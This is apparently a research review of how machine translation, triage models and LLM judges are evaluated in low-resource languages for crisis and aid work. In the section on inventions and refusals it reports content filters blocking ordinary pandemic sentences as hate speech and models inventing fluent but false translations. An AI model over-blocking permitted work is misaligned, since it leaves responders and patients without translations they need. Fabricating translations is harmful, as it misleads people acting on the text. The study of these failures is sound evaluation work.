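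Across all seven sets of output, the average human rating rose closely with both scores. A straight line fitted to the seven points puts a rating of 3 at a BLEU score of 23.5 and a chrF++ score of 45.1, so Bansal and colleagues suggest they may lower the BLEU threshold. If they did, all four languages that are borderline for translation into English would count as usable, and only Dinka would not. But seven points from four languages are very little data for fitting a line. The check also covers only translation into English, so it does not support the thresholds for translation from English, where systems perform worst.

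Some scores may also be too high because the test text was in the systems' training data. Bansal and colleagues suspect this where BLEU is above 55. In English-to-Spanish translation, the seven systems score between 54 and 59 on sentences from medical research, but between 33 and 45 on conversational medical phrases. Research articles and Wikipedia pages are public and often already exist in Spanish, while the phrases come from a collection that the team describes as not public. Contamination could explain the gap, but there are only 104 phrases, and they would score lower anyway because a casual question has more good translations than a technical sentence. The whole test set has also been available for download since 2020, so any part of it could be in a newer model's training data.

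The conversational phrases are closer to what a patient would say, so the Spanish average probably overstates how well the systems would do in a clinic.

### Inventions, refusals and blocked text

Language models sometimes produced fluent English that had nothing to do with the original. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance as a remark about people having ten fingers and ten toes. Gemini turned Dinka advice on protective coveralls into a claim that the World Health Organization had not yet approved masks, and it repeatedly translated "fever" in Nigerian Fulfulde as "frog". A responder might recognize "frog" as an error, but the claim about masks sounds like something an official would say. This happened especially often with medical phrases, and in some of the languages with the weakest translations, the model made up its translation of every one.

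Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, often explaining that it didn't know the language well enough. Refusals and invented sentences both score near zero on BLEU, but a responder who sees a refusal at least knows to find an interpreter. Gemini returned blank output for 79% of the sentences it was asked to translate into Kanuri.

OpenAI's content filters caused another kind of failure by blocking ordinary pandemic sentences as hate speech or other prohibited content, mostly when a GPT model was translating from a low-resource language. With GPT-5.4, the filters blocked 27% of sentences from Lingala, 18% from Luganda and 17% from Sorani Kurdish. Bansal and colleagues scored these as blank because the user gets no translation. Without the blocked sentences, GPT-5.4's BLEU score for Luganda rises from 28 to 35, which would move it from borderline to usable.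 The researchers couldn't tell whether the filters were blocking good translations by mistake or catching mistranslations that really were hateful.

### Three snapshots of Google and Microsoft

The team tested Google and Microsoft on the same sentences in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Coverage improved a lot. When work on TICO-19 began in 2020, more than half of its languages had no commercial translation system, and by 2025 nearly all had one. Quality was less steady. These are some of the larger changes in chrF++:

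| System and direction | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Somali into English | 57.5 | 37.1 | 59.4 |
| Microsoft, Dari into English | 57.4 | 57.5 | 63.1 |
| Microsoft, English into Hausa | 40.9 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Microsoft, English into Pashto | 46.6 | 37.8 | 39.5 |
| Microsoft, English into Somali | 53.0 | 53.0 | 44.9 |

Google's BLEU score for Somali into English also fell, from 38 to 20, and then rose to 40. By the usability rule, the system went from usable to unusable and back. The study doesn't explain the changes, and because the first two tests were two years apart, it can't show when the drop began. Microsoft's Somali score stayed between 54 and 55 throughout, so an agency that noticed the problem in 2025 could have switched to Microsoft's system.

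A score can change even when translation quality doesn't. Google's BLEU score for English into French rose from 34 to 45 and then fell to 35, while its chrF++ score moved by only about three points. A change in punctuation or spacing could have caused this.

### Sentences or whole documents?

Bansal's team gave the systems one sentence at a time, which may have put the language models at a disadvantage. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) compared translating single sentences with translating longer passages, using a test built from the World Health Organization's online courses. The courses were behind a login, and searches of two large web collections found none of their text, so the systems are less likely to have seen this test in training than TICO-19.

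The main test used a course on hand hygiene in nine languages with little or moderate digital text, including Somali, Sinhala and Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. It covered only translation out of English. For the eight languages that both systems support, the average chrF++ scores were:

| System | chrF++ |
|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (54 billion parameters), one sentence at a time | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one sentence at a time | 51.7 |
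| Gemini 2.5 Flash, whole document | 54.9 |

NLLB-200 is Meta's open-weight system for about 200 languages, built only for translation. Most of Gemini's lead over it came from having the whole document as context, which helps a model work out what a sentence refers to and keep terms consistent. That helps with a leaflet, but a text message asking for help has no surrounding document, so the advantage might disappear.

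The two open-weight language models in the test, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 27B, did slightly worse than NLLB, so Merx and colleagues recommend NLLB to people who need an open-weight system. Their study had no human ratings. In an automatic error count by another language model, Gemini made fewer mistranslations but more omissions, which could be just as dangerous in a set of instructions.

### Some implausible scores

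Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested smaller open-weight systems on TICO-19 in 30 languages, scoring translations with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares pieces of words. The 1.2-billion-parameter version of NLLB did best, averaging 32 when translating from English and 41 when translating into English. Aya-101, a language model trained on 101 languages, averaged 22 and 33. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 7 and 14, which is unsurprising for a very small model that officially supports only four of the 30 languages.

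The averages look reasonable, but many of the individual scores don't. Out of English, NLLB has an spBLEU score of 5.6 for Spanish and 45.0 for Nigerian Fulfulde. Spanish is one of the easiest languages for machine translation and Fulfulde one of the hardest. Both studies report chrF++ on the same test set, so it is possible to compare them:

| English into | NLLB, Ticona and Anastasopoulos | Range in Bansal and colleagues |
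|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | 23 | 72–75 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 62 | 22–24 |
| Persian (Farsi) | 73 | 51–56 |
| Dari | 16 | 43–48 |
| Oromo | 53 | 32–44 |

Persian and Dari are varieties of the same language, so scores of 73 for one and 16 for the other are hard to believe. In the same table, Aya-101 scores higher in Spanish (46.8 spBLEU) than in Fulfulde (3.7), as expected. X-ALMA, the fourth system, shows the same reversal as NLLB. It scores 1.9 in Spanish, which it officially supports, and 33.6 in Fulfulde, which it doesn't support.

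Part of the NLLB column may have shifted down by one row. Its Persian score would be normal for Spanish, its Fulfulde score for French, its Oromo score for Nepali and its Kinyarwanda score for Russian. In an alphabetical list of the 30 language codes, each of these languages comes directly after the one whose score it seems to have (*es* and *fa*, *fr* and *fuv*, *ne* and *om*, *ru* and *rw*). But the Tagalog and Tigrinya scores look right where they are, and Spanish's score of 23 is too low to be Sorani Kurdish's, the language before it. In four more rows, the spBLEU and chrF++ scores are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake.

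The evaluation may therefore contain an error, but this has not been established. If some scores are listed next to the wrong languages, the averages and the finding that translation into English is better would still hold. But the table is not a reliable basis for choosing NLLB or X-ALMA for a particular language.

Bansal and colleagues also report some odd scores. GPT-4o gets a respectable BLEU score of 46 for translating Hindi into English, but very low scores on two other automatic measures meant to compare meaning. The low scores don't affect the usability ratings, which use only BLEU and chrF++.

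### One gas leak, five levels of urgency

The second half of Ticona and Anastasopoulos's study is about triage. They had ChatGPT write disaster scenarios, selected 100 and used a small version of NLLB to translate them into 29 languages. Llama 3.2 1B then labelled each one on a six-level scale from Not Urgent to Critical. These are four of the scenarios:

| Scenario | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
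|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak in a residential area | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Tornado in a city centre | Critical | Low | Medium | Critical | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Rivers rising fast, shelters needed | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not Urgent |
| Wind may cause minor damage | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent | No valid label |

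The paper presents these four scenarios because their labels varied the most, so the labels for a typical scenario would vary less. In the table, the model also did poorly in English, where it rated minor wind damage more urgent than a flood. In Amharic, it labelled the gas leak, tornado and flood Not Urgent and gave no valid label for the wind damage, which looks more like a default answer than an assessment of each message. Across all 100 scenarios, the model gave a valid label at least 80% of the time in only 14 of the 30 languages.

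Translation errors account for some of the variation. The Chinese message says that "atmosphere", not gas, is leaking in the residential area, and a person might not rate that as Critical either. The Marathi and Amharic versions of the wind scenario leave out the request for help. The instructions and the example for each level were also in the target language, so a mistake there could affect every label. To separate translation errors from classifier errors, someone would have to translate the scenarios properly and run the model again. Any remaining differences between the labels would then be due to the classifier.

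Ticona and Anastasopoulos acknowledge most of these limits and call the study a work in progress. They still conclude that people, unlike the model, judge urgency consistently across languages. They base this on labels from eight graduate students, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Each student labelled half of the scenarios in English and the other half in their own language. None read Amharic, so the study doesn't show whether an Amharic speaker would have recognised the gas leak as an emergency.

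The published percentages don't fit the conclusion well either. The paper includes two matrices, one for people and one for the model, showing how labels changed between English and translation. In the matrix that matches the figures the text gives for people, none of the scenarios labelled Critical in English stayed Critical in translation, and 29% became Not Urgent. The percentages imply that only about 17 of the 100 scenarios kept the same label. The paper may have mixed up the matrices, because the text also says that the model downgraded Critical scenarios to Low, which happens only in this same matrix. Until someone clears this up, the claim about human consistency is weak.

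The experiment is a good reason not to use a 1-billion-parameter model for triage in many languages, but it is much weaker evidence about larger models.

### Real messages in two scripts

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on 3,153 real WhatsApp messages from pregnant women, mothers and carers. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, which have more digital text than many African languages. People often type the Indian languages in Latin letters, a problem that most tests ignore. A Hindi speaker asking what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy wrote *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye*. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 were in Latin letters rather than in Hindi's own script.

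Annotators labelled each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell, following guidelines that medical experts helped to write. On 200 messages that two annotators labelled separately, they agreed 87.5% of the time. This is what Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-80B did with the emergencies, on average:

| Label given to an emergency | English | Own script | Latin letters |
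|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (correct) | 68% | 67% | 65% |
| Not an emergency | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| Not enough information | 16% | 12% | 19% |

Recall is nearly the same in all three columns, but accuracy on non-emergency messages fell from 83% in the language's own script to 67% in Latin letters, mostly because the models labelled more of them as lacking information. If the service responds to that label with a follow-up question, the patient is delayed but not dismissed.

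Khullar and colleagues estimate that messages written in Latin letters could cause nearly two million extra errors at the organisation that supplied the data. They take the 41 million people it has reached since 2014, assume that 56% write in Latin letters and apply an average performance loss of 8.6%. The estimate therefore relies on one triage message from every person reached, and most of the extra errors would not be missed emergencies. The models miss a third of emergencies in every script, which seems the more serious problem.

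Differences between languages were also larger than the averages suggest. GPT-4o's recall for emergencies was:

| Language | Own script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Punjabi | 80% | 67% |
| Hindi | 75% | 70% |
| Nepali | 75% | 66% |
| Telugu | 65% | 58% |
| Kannada | 50% | 61% |
| Marathi | 39% | 52% |

A service that checked GPT-4o only in Punjabi would not have known that the model missed three in five emergencies in Marathi. The columns contain different messages from different people, so the figures for Kannada and Marathi may be higher in Latin letters only because those emergencies were easier to spot.

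To hold the content constant, the team had GPT-4o translate 453 health questions from the public test HealthBench into both scripts. The overall score, a weighted average of F1 over the three labels, was 5.4 points lower with Latin letters. Converting the real messages from Latin letters into the language's own script also removed most or all of the gap for the two models tested. These results are good evidence that the spelling itself causes much of the gap.

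When GPT-4o rewrote every Latin-letter message in its language's usual script and then reasoned step by step, its overall score on these messages rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but its recall for emergencies fell from 64% to 52%. It worked better to convert only the messages where the model's first answer was that it lacked information, and to accept its first answer for the rest. This raised recall to 69%, which still meant missing about three emergencies in ten.

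## What counts as a correct answer when there is no answer key?

An agency with no trusted answers in a language can pay for some, borrow them from English, or use automatic checks that need no answers. The automatic checks are cheap and catch many bad outputs, but only someone who speaks the language can establish that a message is right. Speakers differ in dialect, spelling and vocabulary, so the judgment also depends on which speaker makes it.

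### Writing new answers

The most direct substitute for an answer key is to collect typical messages, have one person translate them and have another check the translations. Three hundred messages of about 15 words each come to about 4,500 words, which would take a professional translator roughly two days and a reviewer roughly one.

Languages without professional translators need much more work. For *Oral to Web* (2026), 16 data collectors spent 90 days on fieldwork in 42 minority languages of Bangladesh, with 77 speakers and 43 validators. They produced a median of 1,961 short texts per language and about 107 hours of recordings in all. There were fewer than two speakers per language on average, so the "correct" version may reflect the habits of one or two people.

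Speech data is even scarcer. Common Voice is a public collection in which volunteers read sentences aloud and other volunteers check the recordings. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) lists the hours in its version 17:

| Language | Hours recorded | Hours checked |
|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 3,587 | 2,698 |
| Bengali | 1,273 | 54 |
| Hausa | 12 | 4 |
| Amharic | 2.6 | 1.6 |
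| Haitian Creole | 0.01 | 0 |

The Haitian Creole entry amounts to about 36 seconds of speech, none of it checked, more than a decade after the earthquake.

Even a careful reference translation records only one acceptable wording. Collecting two or three independent translations reduces the penalty for paraphrase but multiplies the cost. A reference can also bias the scores towards one product. If the translator edited Google's output instead of starting from scratch, the reference will share much of Google's wording, and Google will score better than it should.

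### Borrowing answers from English

Translating an English test is cheaper than writing a new one because the answer key comes with it. If option C is right in English, it should also be right in Swahili. But any mistakes in the original carry over too. Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of the English test MMLU in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key or an unclear question. Among the virology questions they checked, the figure was 57%.

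Global-MMLU translates these questions. If every flawed question had a wrong key, a model that knew all the right answers would score about 93.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1 already averages slightly more. A model can score higher because not every flaw is a wrong key, and because it may have learned some of the wrong answers. Still, flawed questions may well explain a difference of a point or two between languages near the top of the scale.

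Tests made specifically for translation also have errors. FLORES+ offers professionally translated sentences in more than 200 languages, and its makers set a quality standard of 90%. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi and colleagues (2025) had people assess the translations in Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani, and many fell below that standard. The reviewers also found many of the source sentences too specialised and too closely tied to the English-speaking world.

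Text collected automatically from the web is worse. Kreutzer and colleagues (2022), in *Quality at a Glance*, had speakers inspect samples from 205 collections, each covering one language or language pair. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. Some collections were labelled as the wrong language. Developers use these collections mainly for training, but a test set taken from one will contain the same kinds of errors.

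### Translating back

When nobody on the staff can read the translation, the obvious check is to translate it back into English and compare. This *back-translation* takes seconds and costs almost nothing. It can reveal a missing sentence, a changed number or a lost "not". It can also look perfect when the message is wrong. This example uses Spanish so that more readers can follow it:

| Step | Text |
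|---|---|
| English original, for a patient with a wound | Tell the nurse about any discharge. |
| Spanish output | Informe a la enfermera de cualquier alta. |
| What the patient understands | Tell the nurse about anyone being sent home. |
| Back-translation | Tell the nurse about any discharge. |

The English word "discharge" can mean fluid from a wound or release from hospital. The system wrongly used the second meaning and produced the Spanish word *alta*, which translates back to "discharge". The back-translation would get a BLEU score of 100 even though the patient would not mention an infected wound.

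Using a different system for the return trip wouldn't help here, because "discharge" is a correct translation of *alta*. It would help if a system had learned the wrong word for "fever" and used the same false pairing in both directions. Low-resource languages add another problem, because the return trip is into English, the easier direction. A strong model may guess what a garbled Tigrinya sentence was supposed to mean and produce fluent English, while the residents reading the notice see only the garbled version.

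Back-translation also raises false alarms, since translating a notice back can introduce an error that the notice doesn't have. Suppose that 30 of 100 notices are wrong, and that back-translation flags 20 of them along with 15 of the 70 good ones. Of the 65 notices that pass, 10 are still wrong. The check is useful because it cuts the error rate from 30% to about 15%, but staff can't tell which 10 notices are wrong.

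Rewriting the English first can prevent some of these errors. For example, "discharge from your wound" can be mistranslated as a release from hospital, but that mistake is much less likely with "fluid coming out of your wound."

### Metrics trained on human ratings

Unlike BLEU, COMET (Rei et al., 2020) predicts how a person would rate a translation. A language model converts the original text, the system's translation and the reference translation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A smaller network, trained on translations that people have already rated, then turns those numbers into a score. "Tap water is not safe to drink" can therefore score well even if the reference uses different words.

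COMET costs little to run, but it depends on human ratings and on text for its language model to learn from, and low-resource languages lack both. The standard versions use XLM-R, a model trained on text in 100 languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Somali but not Tigrinya, Yoruba or Lingala. The software will still produce a score for a Tigrinya translation, and the user can't tell from the score that the model had no Tigrinya training text.

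Wang, Adelani and colleagues (*AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, 2024) built a version of the COMET translation metric for African languages. They collected human ratings in 13 African languages and replaced XLM-R with a model that had further training on African text. AfriCOMET's rank correlation with human ratings was about 0.44, where 1 would mean that it ordered translations exactly as people did. If scores and ratings roughly follow bell curves, AfriCOMET would pick the better of two translations about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That can be enough to compare two systems over hundreds of sentences, but it is a weak basis for approving a single notice.

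Li and colleagues (2025) later trained *SSA-COMET* on more than 60,000 new ratings of news translations. It did better than AfriCOMET, but news articles are quite different from text messages asking for help.

These metrics can also miss the details that matter most in an emergency. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) found that the COMET models of the time weren't sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. A wrong dose or street number changes very little of the sentence, so the score may hardly fall. Before relying on a metric, an evaluator can ask a speaker of the language to add an error to each of 30 good translations, such as a changed number, a different place name or a missing "not". If the scores don't drop, the metric can't catch those errors.

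*Quality estimation* works like COMET but needs only the original and the output, not a reference, so an agency can run it on every live message and send the lowest-scoring ones to an interpreter. Without a reference, the score depends entirely on how well the underlying model handles both languages. Scores tend to be least reliable in the languages where translation systems are also weak, and if the estimator and the translation system were trained on the same faulty web text, they may make the same mistakes. Language models used as judges have a similar weakness.

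### Asking the same question in two languages

A common way to check a chatbot without an answer key is to ask it the same question in English and in another language, then compare the answers. If they conflict, at least one is usually wrong.

Agreement is much weaker evidence. Imagine a chatbot that gets 80 of 100 questions right in English and 60 right in Lingala:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
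| Same answer, right | 58 |
| Same answer, wrong | 12 |
| Different answers, only English right | 22 |
| Different answers, only Lingala right | 2 |
| Different answers, both wrong | 6 |

The check flags 30 questions, but 12 of the 20 English errors pass because the chatbot repeats them in Lingala. Agreement between the two answers is weak evidence that they are correct, because both come from the same model. If its training data contained an out-of-date asylum deadline, it may give that deadline in every language. As models get better at transferring knowledge between languages, they will transfer their mistakes too. Some systems translate every question into English before answering, which makes agreement nearly automatic.

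A classifier that flagged every post, whatever the language, would be useless but completely consistent, so it would get a perfect 1 on the Language Robustness Score that Nemkova and colleagues used.

The correct answer can also depend on the user's location. The emergency number is 911 in the United States and 112 across the European Union, so a Spanish speaker in Texas and one in Madrid need different answers. Evaluators should state the user's location in the question before they count a difference between answers as an error.

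### What a native speaker catches

Having native speakers rate the output avoids most of these problems. They can score each message on a scale, mark its errors, or choose between versions. Finding the raters is usually harder than getting through the work. At a minute per message, one person can rate 300 messages in five hours, or less if they only have to accept or reject each one.

*CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) illustrates how much the automatic scores can miss. Its dataset pairs 1,000 crisis events, from 411 scenarios such as floods and explosions, with warnings in English, Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. A language model wrote the English warnings, and two experts in crisis communication reviewed them. One native speaker per language then translated and adapted them. The translators could use machine translation if they revised the result.

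The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to write warnings in all five languages. One version received only a description of the events, while the other also received official US safety guidelines for that kind of disaster. For each version, a native speaker with experience in crisis communication looked at 50 test events with three candidate warnings each. They chose the best, or left the item blank if no candidate was acceptable. These are the Bulgarian results, with the automatic scores at the setting that gave the least random output:

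| | Events only | Events and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 13.8 | 12.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.281 | 0.283 |
| BERTScore | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| Items with no acceptable warning | 0 of 50 | 13 of 50 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it should give credit for synonyms. The versions score nearly the same on all three measures, but when using the guidelines, the annotator rejected every candidate in about a quarter of the items because of errors in the text.

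Only one person judged the Bulgarian output, and a second might have been more lenient. But the German annotator also reported grammatical errors and unfinished text, mostly in the version with guidelines. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so the rejection rate is a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The metrics' failure remains more relevant because evaluators still use all three.

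The study found the problem partly because annotators could leave an item blank. If they had been forced to choose, those 13 items would have been recorded as ordinary preferences. A preference shows which of the three messages is best, even when all three are bad. Even in the events-only version, where the Bulgarian annotator always made a choice, the comments point to flaws in some of the candidates.

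Gonella and colleagues also found a problem in the scoring software. By default, the ROUGE package they used keeps only Latin letters and digits, so it would have kept about 2% of the words and numbers in the Bulgarian references and about 5% in the Greek ones. The team replaced this part of the software. If they hadn't noticed the problem, the scores would have measured how well the digits and foreign names matched. The default setting would also remove nearly all of a message in Tigrinya, Burmese or Bengali.

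### Which Rohingya?

Native speakers can judge a system only after somebody has decided which speakers to ask and what they should count as correct. *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies*, a 2026 field report by Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues, explains why these decisions are hard. It comes from CLEAR Global, the charity that grew out of Translators without Borders, and is mainly about speech technology. Its main example is Rohingya. Between 1.8 and 2.8 million people speak the language, and many of them have fled from Myanmar to camps in Bangladesh.

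Evaluation begins with whether a system serves the right language and variety. Translators without Borders' *Languages in the Rohingya response* (2019) lists six languages in use across the aid effort: Bangla, Chittagonian, Burmese, Rakhine, Rohingya and English. Chittagonian, spoken in the part of Bangladesh around the camps, is related to Rohingya, and aid organisations often hired its speakers as interpreters. But when Translators without Borders surveyed a representative sample of refugees in the largest camp in August 2018, 36% struggled to understand a basic sentence in Chittagonian. A developer who used Chittagonian recordings because Rohingya ones were scarce might run into the same problem.

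A voice system built and tested with Chittagonian speakers could therefore get excellent ratings and still fail more than a third of its users. The survey behind this figure used a simple comprehension test. It is eight years old, and refugees may have learned more Chittagonian since, which is a reason to repeat it before relying on the figure.

CLEAR Global's *Learning review of language inclusion in the Rohingya response* (2023) notes that Bangladesh restricts the employment of Rohingya refugees, and that outsiders find the language hard to learn because it has no widely used written script. So the people best able to judge an AI system's Rohingya output are often refugees whom an agency may not be allowed to hire.

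#### Which script, and whose spelling?

Speech recognition software must write its output in some script. *Rohingya (Hanifi Rohingya) Orthography Notes* (Ishida, 2024) lists four for Rohingya: Hanifi (an alphabet invented in the 1980s), Arabic, Latin and Myanmar. The right choice depends on who or what uses the transcript. A refugee may read only one of the four or none, an aid worker may read only Latin letters, and a translation system needs the script it was trained on.

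The usual measure for speech recognition is the *word error rate*, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is in Hanifi and the software writes Latin letters, the error rate is 100% even when it recognised every word. Google's engineers faced a milder form of this problem in nine Indian languages, because transcribers sometimes wrote borrowed words in Latin letters. *Large-Scale Multilingual Speech Recognition with a Streaming End-to-End Model* (2019), their paper, uses an error rate that accepts a correct word in either script. This measure requires a reliable way to convert one script into the other, which is harder to build when people spell the same word differently within each script.

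Variable spelling causes trouble in a single script too. Haitian Creole makes a convenient example because its variants are well documented. The reference here is *mwen bezwen dlo*, "I need water":

| Transcript | Problem | Word error rate | Error rate if *m* counts as *mwen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m bezwen dlo* | None, a common short form | 33% | 0% |
| *mwen bezwen* | "Water" is missing | 33% | 33% |

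The ordinary error rate counts wrong words, so it scores a harmless spelling variant and a lost request for water as equally bad. Counting wrong letters instead gives 20% for the spelling variant and 27% for the lost request, a small difference. Accepting a list of known variants solves the problem in this case, but speakers of the language have to write the list, and a list that is too broad will count different words as the same.

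Another approach is to match the written text to what the speaker said. *Building African Voices* (2022) found alternate spellings in its texts for Luo, an East African language, and one other language with no standard spelling. After recording, it changed the written prompts to fit the recordings. *Oral to Web* avoids choosing a spelling by transcribing everything in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has a symbol for each speech sound. But few refugees or aid workers can read it, and two dialects that pronounce a word differently get two transcriptions, so a dialect difference can look like an error.

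#### Does it work for women?

An average error rate can hide how badly a system works for women. If 80% of the test recordings are of men, and the word error rate is 15% for men and 40% for women, the overall rate is 20%. CLEAR Global's guide, *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages*, recommends storing each speaker's gender and age with the recording, which lets an evaluator calculate the rates separately.

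Even separate error rates don't cover differences in vocabulary. According to The Economist's *How language problems bedevil the response to crises*, educated Rohingya take their health terms from Burmese, while Chittagonian takes them from Bengali and English. Most Rohingya, especially women, have had little contact with either vocabulary and developed their own words. Women avoid *haiz*, the word for menstruation, and instead say *gusol*, from an Arabic word for washing.

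A system could transcribe *gusol* correctly but translate it as "bath", so that a woman's report of a missed period would read as a complaint about the washing facilities. Neither the word error rate nor back-translation would reveal the mistake, and a male reviewer might miss it too. The 2018 survey report advised organisations to hire female staff with the right language skills to talk to Rohingya women, and evaluations need female reviewers for the same reason.

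Kemp and colleagues argue that no automated benchmark can answer questions like these. They are right that a community must decide which variety to serve, which spellings to accept and which errors matter most, but software can then apply those decisions to thousands of recordings. For instance, people can list accepted spellings and label each speaker's gender in a limited amount of time, and that work improves every later test. The report leaves open where a community's limited time is best spent, and measuring how much each kind of human input changes the results would strengthen its argument.

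### When reviewers disagree

Evaluators often treat disagreement between reviewers as noise, and average it away or go with the majority. In languages with several varieties, that can throw away the most useful result. Suppose that two Rohingya men educated in Burmese and two women with no schooling judge whether three health messages are clear:

| Message | Men | Women | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
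| A | No, no | No, no | 0% |
| B | Yes, yes | No, no | 50% |
| C | Yes, no | Yes, no | 50% |

Message A is bad. B and C have the same average but need different responses. B probably uses terms the women don't know, so the agency should change the wording or record a second version. C's ratings might reflect a careless reviewer, unclear instructions, or a difference that nobody wrote down, such as the district each person comes from. With three men and one woman on the panel, B would pass three to one, and so would every other message with the same problem.

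One split between the men and the women is weak evidence, because if two of the four reviewers accept a message at random, there is a one-in-three chance that they will divide exactly by gender. The pattern becomes informative when it recurs over many messages, so evaluators need to keep each reviewer's individual answers along with their home area, schooling, gender and preferred script.

It also helps to ask reviewers separately whether the meaning is right, whether people they know would understand the text, and whether they would write it this way. The answers can differ, and a "no" to the last question may only mean that the reviewer spells differently. Some objections are political. Translators without Borders warns that word choice in the Myanmar context has implications for identity and politics, so a reviewer might reject a clear name for a place or a people, and the agency would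 still need to know about the objection.

Reviewers can disagree for reasons other than dialect. If one reads a dose as 5 millilitres and another reads it as 15, someone should check the original. If two nurses disagree about whether a message is urgent, they may be applying different medical standards, and written guidelines can settle which one to use. In CrisiLangs, the Greek annotator preferred the warnings written with guidelines, while the other four annotators preferred those written without. The study's design can't show whether Greek readers in general like more specific instructions or only this annotator does. Adding a second Greek reviewer would be the cheapest way to start finding out.

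## Can a language model judge answers in these languages?

A *model judge* is a language model that scores another system's output. Judges are fairly reliable for simple labels, such as whether a chatbot refused a request, even in several Indian languages. They are much less reliable at deciding whether an answer is accurate or suits the person asking. The only way to find out how reliable a judge is in a particular language is to have native speakers check some of its scores.

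### How a model judge works

Suppose an aid agency wants to check a chatbot's answers in Farsi. It prompts the judge model with the question, the chatbot's answer and a *rubric*, which sets out what counts as a good answer. A rubric for asylum advice might give 5 to an answer that is accurate and safe to act on, 3 to one that leaves out a necessary step, and 1 to one that could get the user deported. The judge returns a score, usually with a short explanation. It can also label answers as correct or incorrect, or pick the better of two.

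A language model judge needs no reference answer and can quickly score 5,000 answers. The same work would take a native speaker weeks, and the agency might not be able to find one.

Language models are most tempting as judges where nobody can check their judgments. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight never checked the judge against people, known answers or itself, and three of those eight used it for low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. Another paper built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The only sub-Saharan African languages in the 33 papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

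The main danger is that the judge shares the chatbot's mistakes, such as an old asylum deadline that both learned from the web. Judges may also overlook bad writing. For *M-GATE*, linguists wrote grammar questions in 30 languages, and models accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected correct ones. The best model scored 0.36, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linguists chose sentences that had fooled other models, so everyday mistakes should be easier to catch.

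Favouritism seems to be a smaller problem. The judges in *M-GATE* scored models from their own company only about 0.025 points higher on a five-point scale.

### Asylum questions in English and Farsi

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, published by Mozilla.ai, Pakzad and Nissani tested three guardrails that use language models as judges. They wrote 30 scenarios in English, based on questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot or that officials might use to guide interviews, and used the same scenarios in Farsi. In one, an Iranian asks whether their parents can send money in cryptocurrency, and which sanctions rules make exceptions for education. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small each answered all 60 versions, for a total of 180 answers.

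Three guardrails, FlowJudge, Glider and AnyLLM, each checked every answer against a written policy, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. The policy's requirements included acknowledging that procedures vary by region and recommending a professional on medical and legal questions. FlowJudge scored answers from 1 to 5 and Glider from 0 to 4, while AnyLLM used GPT-5-nano to label each answer as following the policy or not. One author, who is fluent in Farsi and has personal and research experience of migration, rated the same answers.

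The table averages FlowJudge's scores over the two policy languages:

| Answers | Human | FlowJudge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 4.53 | 4.89 | +0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Farsi | 4.31 | 4.70 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o, English | 3.93 | 4.36 | +0.43 |
| GPT-4o, Farsi | 3.66 | 4.59 | +0.93 |
| Mistral Small, English | 4.10 | 4.53 | +0.43 |
| Mistral Small, Farsi | 3.55 | 4.73 | +1.18 |

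The human rater thought all three models did worse in Farsi, but FlowJudge rated GPT-4o and Mistral Small better in Farsi. An agency using FlowJudge to check whether Farsi speakers were getting worse advice would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Glider's scores were 0.49 to 1.79 points lower than the human's, and they didn't show Mistral's weakness in Farsi. On Glider's scale, the human gave Mistral 3.30 in English and 2.36 in Farsi, while Glider gave it 1.86 and 1.87.

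Glider was also very sensitive to the language of the policy. Switching the policy between English and Farsi changed its score for the same answer by at least two points, half of its scale, in 22 of 60 cases for Gemini's answers, 24 for GPT-4o's and 32 for Mistral's (36% to 53%). FlowJudge's scores changed that much in at most two of 60 cases, but it gave nearly every answer a high score, so there was little room for change. AnyLLM's label changed with the policy language in 10% to 21% of cases. It marked 11 of Mistral's 30 English answers as failing under the English policy and three under the Farsi one, while the human marked none as failing.

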